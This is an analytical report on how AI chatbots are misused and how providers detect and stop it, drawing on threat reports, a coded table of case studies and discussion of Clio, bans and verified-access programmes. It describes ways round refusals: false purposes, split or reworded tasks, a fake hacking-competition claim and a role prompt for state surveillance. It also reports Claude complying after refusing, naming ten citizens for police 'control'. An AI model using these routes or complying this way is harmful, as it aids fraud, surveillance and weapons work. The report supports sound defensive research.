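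- A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans in about an hour.
- A researcher built a catalogue of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered toxins that cause paralysis.
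- Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports.

The orthopoxvirus application proposed to find genes that disable an immune defence and show that removing one made the virus less dangerous. Someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to disable that defence could use the same knowledge. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic says Claude's help was "by design", because the classifier exists mainly to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It isn't meant to stop experts from studying new compounds that might become medicines or poisons.

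Making the classifier harder to bypass wouldn't have changed these three cases. Anthropic could block more subjects, and has done so on Claude Fable 5, but the broader block also affects medical research. In 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, Anthropic found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Even among those users, a ban on biology would mostly have blocked harmless work. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

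### The images Grok didn't block

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI made it easier for users of the social network X to edit pictures with its chatbot, Grok. They soon turned photographs of real people into sexualised images on a very large scale. According to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), simple text requests were enough, including plain instructions to remove a woman's clothes.

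The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, put the total at about 3 million, including images of men and children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center examined a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced in 11 days. The Center estimated that 23,000 of the sexualised images showed children. Nobody can tell from an image alone whether the person in it is real or gave consent, so these totals don't measure how many people Grok's users harmed.

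Grok did have some safeguards at the time. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) lists the ones xAI described to the regulator. The company's rules banned sexualising children and depicting people "in a pornographic manner". xAI filtered requests and images, partly by looking for words such as "child", and used databases of known child abuse material. X and xAI said "adversarial users" had deliberately got round these safeguards by using innocent-sounding words.

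Some users may well have jailbroken Grok, but the simple requests that AFP described suggest that many didn't need to. On 8 January 2026, xAI stopped Grok's account on X from producing sexualised images of identifiable people, and extended the measure to its other Grok services on 14 January. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the company's announcement covered edits showing real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". xAI's earlier rule against pornography may not have covered such pictures.

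The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that xAI had launched the tool "without proper safeguards", according to the regulator's news release. Before the scandal, xAI had judged the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk and hadn't considered that large numbers of people might make them.

Grok's output after the new restrictions also suggests that missing safeguards were a large part of the problem. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images from around the new year and found that 53% contained people in minimal clothing. A follow-up, AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that the share had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. Such a quick fall would be surprising if most users had been getting around an effective block. However, xAI had also limited image generation through Grok's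 account on X to paying subscribers, which may have contributed.

AI Forensics found that Grok's website and app could still produce more explicit images than its account on X. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the companies removed more material after journalists asked about it.

Refusals are well suited to preventing this grave harm. By Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning about nudity, xAI could have blocked requests to undress anyone in a photograph with little loss to honest users. Even a block that skilled users could sometimes bypass would probably have prevented many of the images.

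### Stolen and resold access

Some of the people in these cases used accounts or credentials, such as API keys, that belonged to someone else. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model, with the use billed to that customer. GTG-50029, the hacktivist who attacked European political organisations, worked for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software switched between them to hide its activity among the owners' normal traffic. Suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

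Anthropic points out that a thief can sell a stolen key, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and make them appear to come from the owner. Resellers offer similar access to people who can't or don't want to open their own accounts. The reseller behind the orthopoxvirus application served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

A stolen key helps people evade bans and restrictions on where a provider offers its models, but it doesn't by itself make a model less likely to refuse. Microsoft describes a case in which someone stole a customer's key to an image generator but also had to bypass its safeguards to make sexualised pictures of celebrities. Counting every stolen key as a jailbreak would therefore exaggerate how often people defeat refusals.

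The distinction is less clear when the stolen access belongs to a customer with special permissions. Anthropic says some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and failed in every attempt to reach an unreleased version of Claude. If providers reserve more dangerous capabilities for verified users, those users' credentials will become more attractive to steal.

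### What strong refusals can prevent

The value of a refusal depends on what the person can do instead:

Uplift prevented = uplift from the model that refuses − uplift from the best available alternative

A refusal can prevent a great deal of harm if the user's alternative is a much weaker model, as seems to have been the case for the bird flu researcher. It may delay the user only briefly if another company's equally capable model will answer, as may have happened with some scientists on the platform that sent questions to a competitor.

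Strong safeguards are especially useful against known weapons because beginners have the least knowledge of their own. Anthropic's published biology cases include no novice bomb-maker, which is consistent with those safeguards working. But this is weak evidence, since Anthropic selected the cases and may not have detected every attempt.

Anthropic also found no use of its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos-class models, in the operations it reported in September, apart from one case in which someone copied a model's capabilities. Those models have stricter safeguards, but some were also new or unavailable to the public, so people had fewer opportunities to misuse them.

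The gravest cases therefore partly support the objection, because safeguards matter most where the potential harm is severe, and people do try to get round them there. But the best-documented methods were giving a false purpose and splitting up tasks, and no safeguard effectively blocked the Grok images or much of the biology work. If a company only made its existing refusals harder to break, many of these misuses would still be possible.

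## Counting misuse: what the incident records can and cannot show

Weighing a few grave attacks against many minor ones requires a rough count of each. Researchers and companies have counted successful attacks on test prompts, posts on criminal forums, news stories and banned accounts. These counts differ widely, mostly because they measure different things.

### What a jailbreak test measures

Many published jailbreak figures come from laboratory tests. Researchers collect prompts that a model should refuse, apply techniques for getting round the refusal, and report how often they work:

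Attack success rate = harmful answers obtained ÷ attempts made

For the test set in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), researchers gathered prompts in 11 categories of harm and had GPT-4 and then two AI safety experts classify them. They then rewrote the prompts using techniques that ranged from small changes in wording to elaborate stories. This is a sensible way to find out whether a detector can recognise a disguised prompt, but it can't show how many real abusers disguise their prompts, because the researchers decided how many disguised ones to include.

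The number of people harmed through jailbreaks depends on several other quantities:

People harmed = would-be abusers × share who need a jailbreak × share who succeed × average number of people each then harms

A benchmark helps estimate only the third factor. Suppose that 1,000 people want to misuse a chatbot and 50 of them need a jailbreak. Better training cuts the jailbreak success rate from 60% to 6%, so 3 of the 50 succeed instead of 30. The other 950 still get what they want, so the total falls less than 3%, from 980 to 953. If the 27 people who now fail wanted help with a weapon, the training was well worth it, but we can't tell that from the success rate.

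Counts of what criminals discuss have a different weakness. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* analysed more than 7,400 posts about AI on underground sites and found that over 77% concerned ways around the restrictions on public models. But people usually ask for help with things that don't work, so a scammer who gets translations without trouble has no reason to post about them. A post about a method also doesn't show that it worked. Stevens reports in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* that the early jailbreak prompts people shared were mostly unverified and often failed.

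### Misuse in the news, 2023–2024

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) comes much closer to measuring the distinction between jailbreaks and ordinary use. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, gathered 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They found the reports with a tool that monitors news and social media, and with a manual search. Two of the researchers read each report independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

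"Generative AI Misuse: A Taxonomy of Tactics and Insights from Real-World Data" divides the tactics into two groups. Tactics in the first group exploit a system's ordinary capabilities, such as imitating a person's voice, inventing online personas or producing text in bulk. Those in the second attack the system itself, for example by jailbreaking it or corrupting its training data. Nearly nine in ten cases belonged to the first group.

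Even that figure overstates how often malicious people attacked AI systems, because most of the recorded attacks, including all four jailbreaks, were researchers' demonstrations. Marchal and colleagues also broke down the tactics by the user's goal. Without the research demonstrations, that breakdown contains 212 uses of a tactic, of which only two (about 1%) were attacks on a system.

Neither of the two was a jailbreak in the narrow sense. One was a tool that lets artists alter their pictures to spoil any model trained on them without permission. The other was FreedomGPT, a chatbot offered without the usual restrictions, which belongs with the unprotected products of route 5.

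The study is now mainly of historical interest. It ended before people used AI agents to break into networks, and much of it wasn't about chatbots. Impersonation was the most common tactic, but only 3 of the 56 links the study recorded between impersonation and a type of output involved text. The rest involved cloned voices, videos and pictures.

"Exploiting ordinary capabilities" also includes outputs that providers prohibit. It covers sexual images of children, which no reputable provider permits, and fake intimate images of adults. Someone who lied to a chatbot about their purpose might be counted either in this category or as an attacker. The study counts as an attack a case in which a user got ChatGPT to list problematic websites by giving an innocent reason for wanting them, which might be classified elsewhere as ordinary use under a false purpose.

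Marchal and colleagues warn that jailbreaks may happen without publicity, so the true number of attacks could be higher. Journalists can see a fake video of a politician but rarely the conversation that produced a phishing email, so both jailbreaks and plain text requests are easy to miss.

### Later counts that leave out the route

No later dataset seems to repeat the split between exploiting a system and attacking it. Several are larger or more recent, but they sort incidents by other features:

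- *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents from 2019 to 2025. Its "misuse" category combines jailbreaking with deepfakes and disinformation, so its totals can't separate them.
- *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) coded incidents by the kind of harm, its cause and the type of output. Wherever the researchers could identify the tool behind a fake nude image, its makers had built it on an open-source model.
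- TechRound reports an analysis of the 346 cases that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, logged in 2025. Of these, 179 involved fake audio, video or images, and 132 involved fraud.
- The study of 832 banned accounts by Guru and colleagues recorded hacking techniques and risk scores, but not how the users got Claude to help.

The second item suggests that unprotected products play a large part in one serious kind of abuse. None of the four items shows how often people had to get around a refusal.

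The boundary that Marchal and colleagues drew has also become harder to apply, because an attack on a system can consist of ordinary use. Google describes people trying to copy a model's abilities by sending it large numbers of queries through legitimate access.

### "A meaningful share"

AI companies can see the requests users send to their chatbots, which journalists usually can't. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that "a meaningful share of threat activity" falls into a gray zone, where only context separates abuse from innocent use.

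This only loosely supports the claim that much misuse relies on permitted outputs. OpenAI didn't give a percentage or say whether it was counting prompts, accounts or operations. A meaningful share could be a third of all activity or nine-tenths of it. By then the company had reported on more than 40 networks since February 2024, so it could presumably have published a breakdown.

### Sixteen case studies, sorted by route

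OpenAI's reports from October 2025, February 2026 and June 2026 contain sixteen case studies in total. The case studies are detailed enough for a rough count by the five routes: (1) a plain request, (2) a false purpose, (3) a split or reworded task, (4) a jailbreak and (5) a product without safeguards.

Many cases are mixed, so the count needs some rules:

- Each case goes under the route that produced most of the help OpenAI describes.
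- A request that ended in a refusal counts towards no route, because the user got nothing from it.
- A lie told to the victim isn't a false purpose unless the user also told it to ChatGPT to make the request look legitimate.
- A task counts as split only if OpenAI connects the splitting with a refusal. Nearly every operation consists of smaller jobs, so a looser rule would put almost all of them under route 3.
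- If OpenAI's description leaves the main route open, the answer is "not stated".

Three of the cases appear here for the first time. Several users apparently linked to the Chinese government asked for proposals and publicity material for surveillance tools, including one to flag travel by Uyghurs. "Stop News" was a Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain. "Nine—emdash Line", which was probably Chinese, attacked politicians and activists in the Philippines and Hong Kong.

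| Case | Report | Route | What OpenAI describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking malware developer | Oct 2025 | 3 | Refusals of direct requests, then help with parts of the code |
| Korean-language accounts | Oct 2025 | 1 | Narrow programming jobs, draft phishing emails |
| "Phish and Scripts" | Oct 2025 | 1 | Polite emails, small changes to code |
| Scam networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria | Oct 2025 | 1 | Mostly translation and messages |
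| Chinese surveillance proposals | Oct 2025 | 1 | Plans and publicity, with the purpose in plain view |
| "Stop News" | Oct 2025 | 1 | Video scripts, translations, search-friendly descriptions |
| "Nine—emdash Line" | Oct 2025 | Not stated | Hostile posts in bulk, with little on how users asked for them |
| "Date Bait" | Feb 2026 | 1 | Adverts, flirtation, reports on each victim |
| "False Witness" | Feb 2026 | 1 | Mostly translation, some forged documents |
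| "Silver Lining Playbook" | Feb 2026 | Not stated | Emails from a fake consultancy, which users may also have claimed to ChatGPT was real |
| "Trolling Stone" | Feb 2026 | 1 | Articles, comments, instructions for running fake accounts |
| "No Bell" | Feb 2026 | 1 | Articles, one with its political aim stated |
| "Fish Food" | Feb 2026 | 1 | Batches of posts, a plan for election interference |
| Chinese police operations | Feb 2026 | 1 | A refusal to plan a campaign, then editing of status reports |
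| "Data Center Bandwagon" | June 2026 | 1 | Comments, code and work reports, but a refusal to write personal attacks |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | June 2026 | 1 | Comments and cartoons, general advice on a surveillance system |

The totals are:

| Route | Cases |
|---|---|
| 1. Plain request | 13 |
| 2. False purpose | 0 |
| 3. Split or reworded task | 1 |
| 4. Jailbreak | 0 |
| 5. Product without safeguards | 0 |
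| Not stated | 2 |
| **Jailbreak, narrow definition (route 4)** | **0 of 16** |
| **Jailbreak, broad definition (routes 2 to 4)** | **1 of 16** |

If both of the unclear cases involved jailbreaks, the narrow total would be 2 and the broad total 3.

The broad total depends heavily on the rule about lies. In six cases, users had ChatGPT write as an invented person or for an invented firm: "Phish and Scripts", the scam networks, "Date Bait", "False Witness", "Silver Lining Playbook" and "Data Center Bandwagon". Counting each of these as a false purpose would raise the broad total from 1 to 7. That reading seems too loose, because asking for a letter from a fictional lawyer doesn't necessarily mislead the model about who is asking. But OpenAI's descriptions don't always show whether the prompts made clear that the sender was fictional. The narrow total is zero under either reading.

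Users typed or uploaded something that revealed the misuse in at least seven of the thirteen route 1 cases, even though their requests were "plain". A user in "Trolling Stone" asked for help carrying out instructions that required each fake account to post 20 times a day. One in "Tech and Tariffs" called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with coordinated comments. These users didn't need a jailbreak, but a more cautious model could have refused some of their requests.

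### One group, three different answers

The count treats each case study as one unit, which hides a good deal. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a case, labelled GTG-14021, that shows how much the choice of unit matters. The accounts belonged to people linked to Chinese police and state security bodies, who used Claude for "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Anthropic found three operations:

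- A police academy student asked Claude for a weekly stability report, and Claude refused. The student asked again and got usable guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control", including close monitoring and coercive interviews.
- A city's cyber police unit used Claude Code to track politically sensitive incidents, query a government surveillance database and write daily reports.
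- A local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad and research the venues of overseas protests, including the route of a march in Vancouver. The bureau turned its method into a manual for its staff.

Anthropic concluded that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly". In one operation, Claude refused but then complied after further requests, while in another it complied over many sessions without any intervention.

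The student's case belongs under route 3 if the second request only reworded the first, or route 4 if it used a technique to get around the refusal. Anthropic doesn't say which. The bureau's case is also hard to classify, because its manual included a prompt for Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the Chinese state. Researchers often class role-play as a jailbreak technique, but this role described the user's real job, so the prompt hardly misrepresented the user's purpose.

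Under the broad definition, someone counting cases could record GTG-14021 as one jailbreak out of one, because the chatbot complied after first refusing. Someone counting operations might record one out of three. Someone counting requests would probably find that jailbreaks were a tiny share, since the daily reports and briefings must have taken far more requests than the student's report did.

Severity doesn't resolve the question. Anthropic considered the research on protest venues the most serious part and doesn't mention any refusal of it, but the student's list could have led the police to ten identifiable people.

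### Which cases the companies publish

Even if coded perfectly, OpenAI's sixteen cases would cover only the misuse that OpenAI found and chose to publish. Half of them are influence operations, which need little that a model would refuse. None involves biological or conventional weapons, where jailbreaks are more likely. Anthropic did publish such cases in its September 2026 report, but it says the cases in that report "aren't typical misuse".

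The sample is also small and far from random. If one operation in ten involved a jailbreak, even a random sample of sixteen would contain none about 19% of the time (0.9^16).

Other companies have published kinds of cases that OpenAI's sixteen don't include. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a China-linked group that asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system it had already broken into. Gemini declined to give details. The group then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, and Gemini helped. An Iranian group similarly posed as students. Google describes both as bypassing safeguards, though it adds that the first group's prompts would have been harmless from a real competitor. Adding these two cases to the sixteen would raise the broad total from 1 in 16 to 3 in 18 and leave the narrow total at zero.

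The zero for route 5 does not show how common that route is. OpenAI was reporting on ChatGPT, which has safeguards, so abuse of an unprotected model would hardly ever appear in its records as the main route. The company did see signs that some users also used other models, as in the Chinese police case.

Companies may also fail to notice successful jailbreaks, or prefer not to publish them because they are embarrassing and other people might copy them. Reporting a refusal, by contrast, makes a company look careful. Three of OpenAI's case studies mention an outright refusal, and none describes a technique that defeated one, though that might be because nobody used such a technique.

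It is hard to say which way imperfect detection would skew the count. A jailbreak attempt may contain odd text that sets off an alarm, while a polite email doesn't. But a successful jailbreak may have got past the alarm as well as the model. Suppose there are 100 operations, 20 using jailbreaks and 80 making plain requests. The table shows what a company would find under two assumptions about which kind it detects better.

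| Jailbreak operations detected | Plain-request operations detected | Jailbreaks found | Plain requests found | Apparent share of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 1 | 16 | 6% |
| 20% | 5% | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The true share is 20% in both rows. A company that published its detection rates could correct for this, but it would first need to know how many operations it had missed.

Tips from outsiders reduce the problem a little, because they don't depend on what the prompts look like. OpenAI began investigating "No Bell" after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic found its Kenyan case after a tip from OpenAI. But outsiders mostly notice what operators publish, which may be another reason influence operations are so prominent.

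### Weighting by severity

Counting cases treats a batch of ignored posts as equal to the theft of a company's customer records. Weighting each case by the harm it caused can reverse the ranking of misuse types, and weighting by how much the chatbot helped can reverse it again.

| Route | Incidents | Average harm | Total harm | Share of harm due to AI | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
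| Plain requests | 900 | $1,000 | $900,000 | 50% | $450,000 |
| False purposes and split tasks | 90 | $20,000 | $1,800,000 | 20% | $360,000 |
| Jailbreaks | 10 | $500,000 | $5,000,000 | 5% | $250,000 |

Jailbreaks account for 1% of the incidents but 65% of the harm. If the people who used them were skilled attackers who would have done nearly as much damage without AI, jailbreaks again rank last when measured by the harm AI added. That ranking assumes AI was responsible for only 5% of the harm in the bottom row. If its share were half, AI would have added $2.5 million of harm in those ten incidents, far more than in the other two rows combined.

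Companies rarely publish the data needed to fill in the last two columns. The closest evidence is that Guru and colleagues gave above-average risk scores to the few accounts that used AI to move through a victim's network, but those scores include potential as well as actual harm.

Many harms also have no obvious monetary value. Weighting incidents by severity would mean comparing the student's list of ten citizens with a pensioner's lost savings, and reasonable people would choose different weights.

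When a few incidents account for most of the harm, missing even one can change the ranking. If investigators discovered one more plain request in the example, and it had led to a $10 million theft, total harm would rise from $7.7 million to $17.7 million, and the share from plain requests would rise from 12% to 62%.

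## Detecting abuse across accounts and stopping it outside the chatbot

A company can report only the abuse it finds, and it would seldom recognize a polite email or a routine script as abuse from that request alone. Account-level detection examines an account's activity over weeks or months. Some abuse still gets through or comes from models that nobody monitors, but email providers, social networks, app stores and banks may be able to stop it.

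### From a warning sign to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists six steps for the team that investigates misuse of Claude: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

The first warning may come from a classifier, Anthropic's enforcement staff, another company or something published online. The warning is rarely conclusive, so investigators look at what else the account has done and which other accounts are linked to it. When Anthropic investigated the Russian team that built software for attack drones, it found nine linked accounts, eight of which contained only ordinary freelance work. The Korean-language accounts that OpenAI banned in 2025, by contrast, looked more suspicious together than separately.

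Summaries like those Guru and colleagues used make a long history manageable. The researchers gave each account a risk score that covered the user's activity across Anthropic's chat, programming and developer services.

Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who was responsible. Anthropic can ban an account without knowing who is behind it. For example, it banned the account used for the anti-torpedo proposal, though it couldn't connect the user to a specific organisation.

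After a ban, Anthropic uses its findings to improve its classifiers and shares some of the findings with governments and other companies. The findings often include indicators, technical traces such as a web domain, a server's address or the internal name of an app, which other companies can search for in their own records. Anthropic published several indicators for the studio behind the 20 dating apps and gave others, including the names the studio used in the app stores, directly to Apple and Google.

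Users' technical skill is of little use as a clue to abuse. Guru and colleagues found that it correlated only weakly with the rest of their risk score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. Many of the most dangerous users stood out mainly because they had built software that let the AI carry out a long series of steps by itself, so Anthropic is developing ways to detect this.

### How weak evidence adds up

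A filter that sees one request has to act on one piece of evidence, while an investigator can combine many. Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a fraudster. Suppose also that a certain kind of request, such as one for a letter in an invented person's name, appears in 30% of fraudsters' accounts and 10% of honest ones. Finding such a request triples the odds that the account belongs to a fraudster. If an investigator finds *n* independent signs of the same strength, then:

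Odds of fraud = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 3^*n*

| Signs found | Chance that the account belongs to a fraudster |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 86% |

Blocking everyone who showed one sign would nearly always be a mistake, but ten signs would justify a close look and perhaps a ban.

In practice, signs of abuse are rarely independent. A marketing agency might write in batches, in several languages and in the voices of imaginary customers, all for the same innocent reason, so its tenth sign would add much less evidence of abuse than its second. A person should therefore review the account before anyone closes it. The method also can't catch a thief who asks for one payment reminder and never comes back, because the account contains no other signs.

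### Finding patterns with Clio

Investigators can follow up a warning only if something produces one. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic looks for patterns of use without deciding in advance what to look for. Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", works in four steps:

1. A model notes features of each conversation, such as its topic, language and length, and leaves out private details.
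2. Software converts the topic descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar topics have similar numbers, and sorts the conversations into groups.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group.
4. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories, which analysts can browse. They can also colour the groups by features such as the share of requests that Claude refused.

Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to generate search-engine spam. A single request for an article full of search terms looks like ordinary marketing, so the abuse became visible only when Clio grouped similar requests from many accounts. Anthropic also uses Clio to find subjects on which its classifiers flag too much or too little.

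To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

The 94% measures how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, not how well it detects abuse. Correct sorting would put a fraudster's payment reminder in the same group as a supplier's.

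Clio also discards any group that comes from too few accounts, to protect people's privacy. This makes it better at finding networks of accounts than single accounts. The French network of about 70 fake newsrooms used one Claude account, so Clio could have missed it unless other users were making similar requests. Investigators need other methods for such cases.

### Privacy and mistaken suspicion

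Clio's summaries let analysts study general use without reading people's conversations. A model then checks the description of each group of conversations and removes any that contain private information. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the groups that analysts would see.

That result comes from testing, not from a mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues say formal methods are difficult to apply to written descriptions. One such method, differential privacy, limits how much a result can reveal about any one person. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from these descriptions. It explains that the last safeguard is itself a language model, which grades each description from 1 (contains details such as names) to 5 (contains only general information).

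People under investigation have less privacy, because a company can't ban a network without identifying its accounts. An investigation can also expose people who never chose to use the company's product. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had sent Claude requests from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One customer, an engineer for a Chinese state-owned company, had revealed working login details for several major companies.

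An account in such a network can contain requests from many people. An investigator who assumed that only one person used it could attribute one customer's suspicious request to another, or see a pattern that no individual had created.

Appeals give a rough idea of how often providers ban people by mistake. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic granted about 11% of appeals against its bans, restoring less than 0.4% of all the accounts it banned. The real error rate could be higher, since many innocent users may switch to another chatbot without appealing.

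Mistaken suspicion can harm users even if they keep their accounts. OpenAI refuses more requests from accounts it considers higher risk and lets its monitoring systems examine more of their context. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that safety checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work. This may include work with no obvious connection to hacking, or work that simply involves a long-running agent.

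### Where banned users go

A ban may only move abuse to another account. When Anthropic banned the biology platform's accounts in May 2026, it worked with partners to shut down the networks that carried the platform's traffic and shared its findings with other AI companies and governments. The operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform again under new identities. Its customers continued to reach Claude through other companies.

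Anthropic had a similar problem with Alibaba, a Chinese technology company that it accuses of training its models on Claude's answers. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

How much a ban disrupts an operation depends partly on how quickly the provider finds it again:

Share of time without access = days until return ÷ (days until return + days until next ban)

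If a banned group returns after 3 days and the provider takes another 60 days to find it, repeated bans deny it access only about 5% of the time. If the provider finds it in 3 days, that rises to 50%. The group may also lose unfinished work and have to pay for new accounts.

A banned user can also switch to a downloadable model running on their own computer. The user in China who built the program for planning attacks on air defences had already connected it to such a model while still using Claude. A ban may leave users like this with weaker help, but no provider can see what they do next.

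Other operations use several companies' products from the start. The dating-app studio used some models to write its messages and an image-editing model for profile pictures. The image company would have had little reason to suspect fraud from requests for attractive portraits, but Anthropic's findings gave it evidence it couldn't have found in its own records.

Shared indicators can go out of date quickly. GTG-20006, the Russian group whose AI agents kept rebuilding its malware, also used AI to register new web domains. A company that searched its records only for the old domains and files could miss the group's next attack.

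### Checking who is asking

Companies can also ask honest users to prove who they are. The hackers behind both the espionage and extortion campaigns of 2025 claimed to be legitimate security testers, and Claude had no way to check. Trusted-access programmes let companies verify such claims in advance and give approved users more help with dual-use work.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access, which replaced a single level in October 2026. OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, has two levels.

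| Level | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming security flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |
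| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking repairs |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, controlled research on security flaws |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details, and those that want Red Team Access must also prove that they do security testing. The US government helps Anthropic review applications for Specialized Access. Even approved users may not use Claude for extortion or election interference, or make requests with a stated malicious purpose.

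For Daybreak, OpenAI requires individual applicants to prove their identity and use a physical security key to sign in. Businesses go through a separate identity check before OpenAI decides whether they are eligible.

The programmes' security rules are meant to make verified accounts harder to steal. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will ban long-lived keys. A seven-day limit might have cut short the ShinyHunters attacks that relied on one stolen key.

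Both companies also restrict what verified users can do for their own customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a separate programme for security companies, which can use the models in their work for customers but can't give those customers direct access. Safeguards can include activity logs, human oversight and limits on which systems the companies may test. These rules are meant to prevent a verified company from becoming a reseller like the ones in Anthropic's biology cases.

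As models become more capable, the providers ask for stronger evidence. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some older OpenAI models, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards at that level. Users need Daybreak Red approval to get fewer refusals from those two models.

Verification burdens honest users. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company may reject organisations because of the legal environment where they operate, and that it is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Some legitimate testers will therefore not qualify. Mistakes can also shut out people who have already qualified. In a forum post titled *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, an OpenAI user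 describes losing access after more than a month and then being told they were ineligible when they reapplied.

Neither company seems to have published figures on how many verified users later abused their access, or how much misuse the checks prevented. Anthropic says reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than its two-week target because of high demand, which suggests that security workers want the access but doesn't show whether the checks keep criminals out. OpenAI has published refusal rates from its tests of jailbreaks aimed at getting help with hacking, in which GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

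These programmes can't do much about the payment reminder. A company can reasonably ask for identification from people who want to develop exploits, but requiring it to write business emails would affect nearly everyone with an office job.

### Controls where the harm happens

Email providers, social networks and banks have evidence that never appears in a chatbot conversation. Their controls can also work no matter which model or person wrote the text.

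An email filter can examine the sender's address, links and attachments as well as the words, which may not be enough on their own. The German university's filter missed nearly all the AI-written emails in the test, although blocking the reused sender names would have stopped many of them.

Social networks can see when people opened their accounts, which accounts post together and who follows them. Removing an account with a large audience may do more damage to an influence operation than cutting off its chatbot. The group could replace the chatbot in days, but an account with more than 600,000 followers, like the one behind the most-viewed "Fish Food" tweet, might take years to rebuild. But a network has to be sure the account is part of the operation, since a real person may have chosen to repeat the operation's message.

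Advertising companies can check whether an advertiser is a real business before showing its adverts. They could ask a dating agency for registration documents and examine its website, whereas a chatbot company can't tell from a request to translate a flirtatious message whether the agency exists. The "Date Bait" scam apparently found many of its victims through adverts, so rejecting the adverts might have prevented more harm than refusing the translations. But scammers can forge documents, and strict checks would delay small businesses with little paperwork.

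App stores can remove a fraudulent app and stop its developer from publishing another. Losing access to the stores could hurt the dating-app studio more than losing Claude, since it could switch to another model but would struggle to find American customers without Apple's or Google's store. The studio had designed its apps to deceive the stores' reviewers, so a single inspection before publication wasn't enough. Anthropic doesn't say whether the stores later removed the apps.

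Banks can intervene at the last stage, when the victim tries to pay. They may block a suspicious payment, as one bank did for the retired doctor in the Reuters experiment, or delay it to give the customer time to reconsider. If the payment is legitimate, a delay does less harm than a refusal because the money still arrives.

Suppose a bank holds 10,000 large first-time transfers for a day. Twenty of them, averaging $5,000, are going to scammers, and a quarter of those victims cancel during the delay. The bank saves them $25,000, so the policy is worthwhile if the delay costs the other 9,980 customers less than about $2.50 each. The cost might be that low for a gift to a relative, but not for a deposit on a house.

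Delays probably help most with scams that depend on panic, such as a fake tax demand. A romance scammer has had weeks to gain the victim's trust and can explain the delay in advance. A call from the bank might help more in that case, particularly if the staff ask whether the customer has ever met the person they are paying.
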